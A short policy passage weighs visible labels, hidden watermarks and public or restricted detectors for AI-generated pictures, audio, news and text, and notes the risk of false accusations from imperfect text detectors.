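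Visible labels are most justified on realistic pictures, video and audio of real people or events, and on news that no person has checked. Viewers are most likely to make a serious mistake about this content, and it often deserves the lower opinion that a label brings. For adverts, illustrations and short stories, a hidden mark with a public detector would let a suspicious buyer check without lowering everyone else's opinion. People can also use a public detector to test whether they have removed a mark, a risk OpenAI has accepted for pictures and audio. For text, keeping access to detectors limited makes more sense for now, because a teacher or employer with an imperfect detector can do a lot of harm to someone who wrote every word.
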